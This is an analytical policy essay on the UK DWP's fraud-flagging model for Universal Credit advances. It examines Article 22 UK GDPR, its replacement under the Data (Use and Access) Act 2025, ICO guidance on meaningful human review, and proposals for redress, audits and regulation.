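Keeping the features and cut-off secret also limits scrutiny, because outsiders can test a model much more thoroughly if they have it. Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, described one such test at the mySociety event. After a year and a half, the journalists obtained the code for a system that predicted welfare fraud in Rotterdam. They found that it discriminated against women, parents, people on lower incomes and people from migrant backgrounds.

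An independent body could run similar tests on the Advances model in confidence. DWP has already shown classified information to the IMA for its inquiry into nationality, but the IMA described it only in general terms, so the public cannot check its conclusion. If a reviewer published its test methods and the error rates for each group, people could judge its conclusions without learning which details raise a score.

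## Human review and redress in law and in practice

DWP's main answer to criticism of the Advances model is that an employee makes every decision. This matters legally because UK data protection law gives people extra rights when software alone makes an important decision about them, but not when a person has a meaningful part in it. Parliament rewrote these rules in 2025, over ORG's objections.

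### What Article 22 protected

Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It covered decisions based on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate something about a person, such as their risk of committing fraud. Earlier guidance from the regulator, the ICO, titled *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, described Article 22 as a restriction on when organisations could automate decisions. An organisation therefore had to qualify for an exception before it started automating, whether or not anyone complained.

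As exceptions, an organisation could automate a decision if a contract with the person made it necessary, if the person had given explicit consent, or if the law authorised it and provided suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person could give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Under the third, the Data Protection Act 2018 required the organisation to tell the person about the decision in writing. The person then had a month to ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not fully automated.

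Article 22's exception for legal authority is important for benefits because the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. DWP could therefore probably have automated many decisions lawfully, as long as it told claimants and reconsidered decisions on request. Most companies had no such statute, so the later reform probably changed more for them than for DWP.

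### The replacement

The Conservative government tried to replace Article 22 through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which Burke criticised in March 2023. The bill fell in 2024, when the government called a general election before Parliament had passed it. Labour revived much of it that autumn in a new bill, which became the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* on 19 June 2025. Its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). The lawyer Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the rules are not retroactive, so Article 22 still governs earlier decisions.

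Articles 22A to 22D reverse the starting point. An organisation may now let software make a significant decision alone, provided that it offers safeguards, with two restrictions:

- If the decision uses special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the organisation needs explicit consent. Otherwise it must show both a substantial public interest and that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the law requires or authorises it.
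- The organisation cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for which it does not have to weigh the effect on people's rights.

In principle, then, DWP could let the Advances model refuse requests by itself. DWP would face the stricter test if the model used health data, but it keeps the model's inputs secret, so claimants cannot tell which test would apply.

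Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the information has to be about the particular case. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation has a month to respond to a challenge, and can take two more months if the case is complex.

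A month would be too long to wait for an advance. The first regular Universal Credit payment usually arrives about five weeks after the claim, so a claimant who successfully contested a refusal might get the advance when the need for it had nearly passed.

Ministers can also change which cases the rules cover. Article 22D lets them make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but a government with a large majority could probably use this power to take a disputed system outside the rules. It could also use the power to bring a system within the rules or to add safeguards.

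### ORG's objections and the case for the change

In its briefing *Data Bill Will Set Back UK Economy and Rights* (2023), ORG objected that the first bill removed "the right to say no to automated decision-making". People could still appeal, but ORG thought this would be of little use because they lacked the access and resources to examine how an AI system worked. It also expected redress to become slower, because people would have to use the offending organisation's own complaints procedure before going to the regulator. ORG warned that complaints could routinely take 20 months or longer.

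ORG returned to the subject on 6 December 2024 in an open letter to Peter Kyle, the technology secretary. Nineteen organisations, including Amnesty International UK and the Public Law Project, signed it, along with more than 30 individuals. The signatories accepted that AI had benefits but feared that people would be "forced to prove their innocence when machines get it wrong" (Open Rights Group, 2024). They said a student could challenge an algorithmic A-level grade under the existing law but not under the proposed one. Neither the briefing nor the letter names Burke.

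The letter's claim about A-levels was too strong. Under the Act as passed, an organisation must let people contest a solely automated decision, so a student could still challenge a grade. The briefing described the loss more accurately. Under Article 22, students could argue that an exam board had no right to leave the decision to an algorithm, and a successful argument might have helped everyone. Now each student would usually have to ask the board to review their own grade. That favours people with the time and confidence to complain, and people claiming benefits often have neither.

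Erskine-Fox notes that the reform was meant to make it easier for organisations to let software make important decisions alone. The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), argues that automation can give people quicker and more consistent decisions and improve fraud detection, but that uncertainty about the rules puts some organisations off. Among larger UK firms, 34% named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI. The old rules could hinder harmless automation because they covered decisions in a person's favour as well as refusals.

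The argument from savings is weaker for DWP. The ICO cites the department's estimate that algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. But DWP says its employees make the final decisions, and Article 22 did not stop software from helping them. The savings therefore give little reason to relax the rules on decisions that software makes alone. In addition, 91% of UK adults are concerned that computers will increasingly make important decisions about them without human input.

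### Does the law cover a flagged advance request?

Whether a decision is solely automated depends largely on the employee's check. The Act now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the Act does not specify what else makes it meaningful.

The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance on automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May 2026. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work with the same powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The final guidance was due in winter 2026, according to the ICO's list of guidance in preparation, *Technology*. In mid-November the regulator still described it as forthcoming (Information Commission, *AdTech 3.0*,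 2026). The draft is therefore the best indication of the regulator's views, but it could change.

The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a person should review every decision before it takes effect, because spot checks leave some people with no human involvement. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, have the discretion and authority to change the outcome, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

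DWP's check meets much of this on paper, since an employee deals with every flagged request and can approve or decline it. Training is harder to judge because DWP entered "N/A" for it in the model's public record. Hiding the flag from employees also fits awkwardly with the draft, because they cannot allow for a model's weaknesses if they do not know that it picked out the case. But hiding it also prevents them from simply deferring to the model, which probably matters more. The ICO seems to have been thinking of reviewers who see the software's recommendation.

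DWP could show that the check is meaningful by publishing how long employees spend on each request and how often they approve the ones the model flagged. It could also have two employees review the same requests separately. If they often disagreed, the outcome would depend too much on who reviewed the request. DWP could also report how many refusals it later reversed, though this would miss honest claimants who gave up.

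If the check is meaningful, the refusal is not solely automated, so Article 22C does not apply and the claimant has no right under it to an explanation of what the software did. They can still ask DWP for their personal data, challenge the refusal through the benefits system or bring a discrimination claim.

The referral itself has to be considered separately, because no employee decides which requests to hold. *What is ADM?*, another part of the ICO's draft, describes a system that predicts patients' level of risk and uses the prediction to triage them. The ICO treats this as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved in the triage. The model sorts requests for advances in a similar way.

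For the rules to apply, the hold must also have a significant effect. The ICO says automatically freezing a bank account over possible fraud can be significant, and that organisations should consider the effect on people's finances, including access to benefits. A one-day hold is much milder than most account freezes, but it will harm some people more than others. The draft advises organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can reliably tell who will be seriously affected. DWP would struggle to tell, since everyone who asks for an advance is supposed to need money quickly.

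DWP could reply that the referral is only a step towards a decision that an employee makes. This reading is reasonable and probably the safer prediction of how a court would treat a short delay. However, the Act's separate rules for law enforcement give some support to the other side. They let an authority withhold the usual safeguards to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime, provided that a person reconsiders the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Parliament evidently thought that a machine's first step could be a decision even if a person looked at it soon afterwards. Those rules probably do not govern ordinary requests for advances, but the arrangement is similar.

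If the referral did count, a right to human intervention would add little for claimants, because an employee is already about to look at the case. They would mainly benefit from learning that software had delayed their payment, and why.

### Harm before there is anything to appeal

Suppose a claimant with no food asks for an advance on a Thursday, the model flags the request, and an employee approves it the following Tuesday, which is a longer delay than is typical. By then the claimant may have borrowed at high interest or missed a rent payment. An appeal would not help, because DWP has granted the request.

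Review can correct the decision here without undoing the harm. A strict time limit on checks would probably help this claimant more than a better right of appeal. DWP could also pay part of the advance while it checked the rest, although it would lose some of that money to fraud.

Suspending someone's existing benefit can do much more damage. In October 2023 the Guardian reported on Bulgarian claimants whose benefits DWP had suspended. Kate Osamor, a Labour MP, believed one of the department's algorithms had mistakenly led to dozens of people losing their payments. A suspension stops payments while DWP decides whether the person is entitled to them, so claimants can go without income for some time before there is a final decision to contest. They also have to prove their entitlement, and may not know what made DWP suspicious.

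John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, said his office had looked at DWP's tools and found sufficient human intervention. His view carries weight because the regulator could ask for information that the claimants and their MP did not have. The reporting also did not establish that an algorithm caused the suspensions. Officials might have chosen these claimants for other reasons, and some of the suspensions might have been justified.

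An official can be involved at every stage and still suspend the wrong person's benefits, or take months to correct the mistake. Judging the Bulgarian cases requires knowing why DWP selected each claim, what evidence the official had before stopping the money, how long the suspension lasted and whether DWP paid the arrears. A general finding about human intervention does not provide this information, and the IMA did not publish enough detail from its later inquiry to establish it.

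People can complain to the data protection regulator, but this is unlikely to get their money back quickly. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June 2026 critics threatened the regulator with legal action and accused it of ignoring thousands of complaints. They compared its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin". The 2025 Act requires organisations to have their own complaints procedures, which the ICO said would begin on 19 June 2026. These procedures could settle simple mistakes sooner or, as ORG feared in 2023, add another stage before anyone independent looks at the case.

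### ORG's later proposals

By August 2026 ORG was putting less emphasis on individual challenges. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for the group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that people should not have to discover and fight unlawful systems themselves. He says that telling someone software affected their case does little good if it only points them towards more paperwork. He wants the state to find and prevent problems.

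Mackenzie-Gray Scott also doubts that human review is enough. He sorts public tasks by how routine they are and by whether errors could interfere with human rights. Checking advances for fraud seems to belong with the routine tasks where errors could matter a great deal. He warns that when a system performs well on these tasks, reviewers can become careless because they come to expect it to be right. DWP's practice of hiding the flag and mixing in low-risk requests is a sensible defence against this.

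The paper makes eight proposals. Public bodies would assess a system's effect on equality, data protection and human rights before using it, and would need fresh permission to use it for a new purpose. High-risk systems would lose their approval after a set period unless the authorities renewed it. Auditors would test systems regularly, and public bodies would have to report errors, perhaps through the ATRS. An independent regulator, answerable to Parliament, would enforce these rules and could stop a system from going live. The other two proposals, on avoiding dependence on suppliers and developing open-source AI, are of little relevance to the Advances model, which DWP built without an outside company.

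Impact assessments would be fairly cheap, but DWP already carries some out, and the Equality Act already requires public bodies to consider discrimination. The gain would come mainly from doing the assessments before launch and publishing them, as Mackenzie-Gray Scott recommends. For the Advances model, this might have revealed the problem with older claimants before 2025, although DWP could not have measured the results of live referrals in advance. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also acknowledges the risk that departments might treat the assessment as a form to fill in.

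Regular audits look more useful for this model. They could show how much fraud it misses in each group without making its sensitive details public.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott does not estimate what his proposals would cost. The cost could matter for a small model such as the Advances model, which directly saves less than £1.7 million a year. Audits at a hypothetical £250,000 a year would use up about 15% or more of that. They would still be worthwhile if they prevented many wrongful delays or showed that DWP should replace the model. DWP could reduce the cost by auditing low-risk tools less often.

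A new regulator would cost much more in total but would cover the whole public sector, which by the paper's count has over 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. An annual budget of £20 million, again an invented figure, would be only about 0.6% of that sum. But a new body would take years to set up and would overlap with the Information Commission and the equality regulator. Giving those two more money and a clear duty to inspect government algorithms might achieve much of the same result sooner. The case for a separate body is stronger if the problem is that the existing regulators are reluctant to confront departments, because more money would not fix that.

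Most of these measures would prevent future errors without compensating people for past ones. A claimant whose benefit DWP wrongly suspended would still need someone to restore the payments, pay the arrears and deal with any resulting debts. An incident report could alert DWP to others in the same position, but it would help them only if the department then had to reopen their cases.
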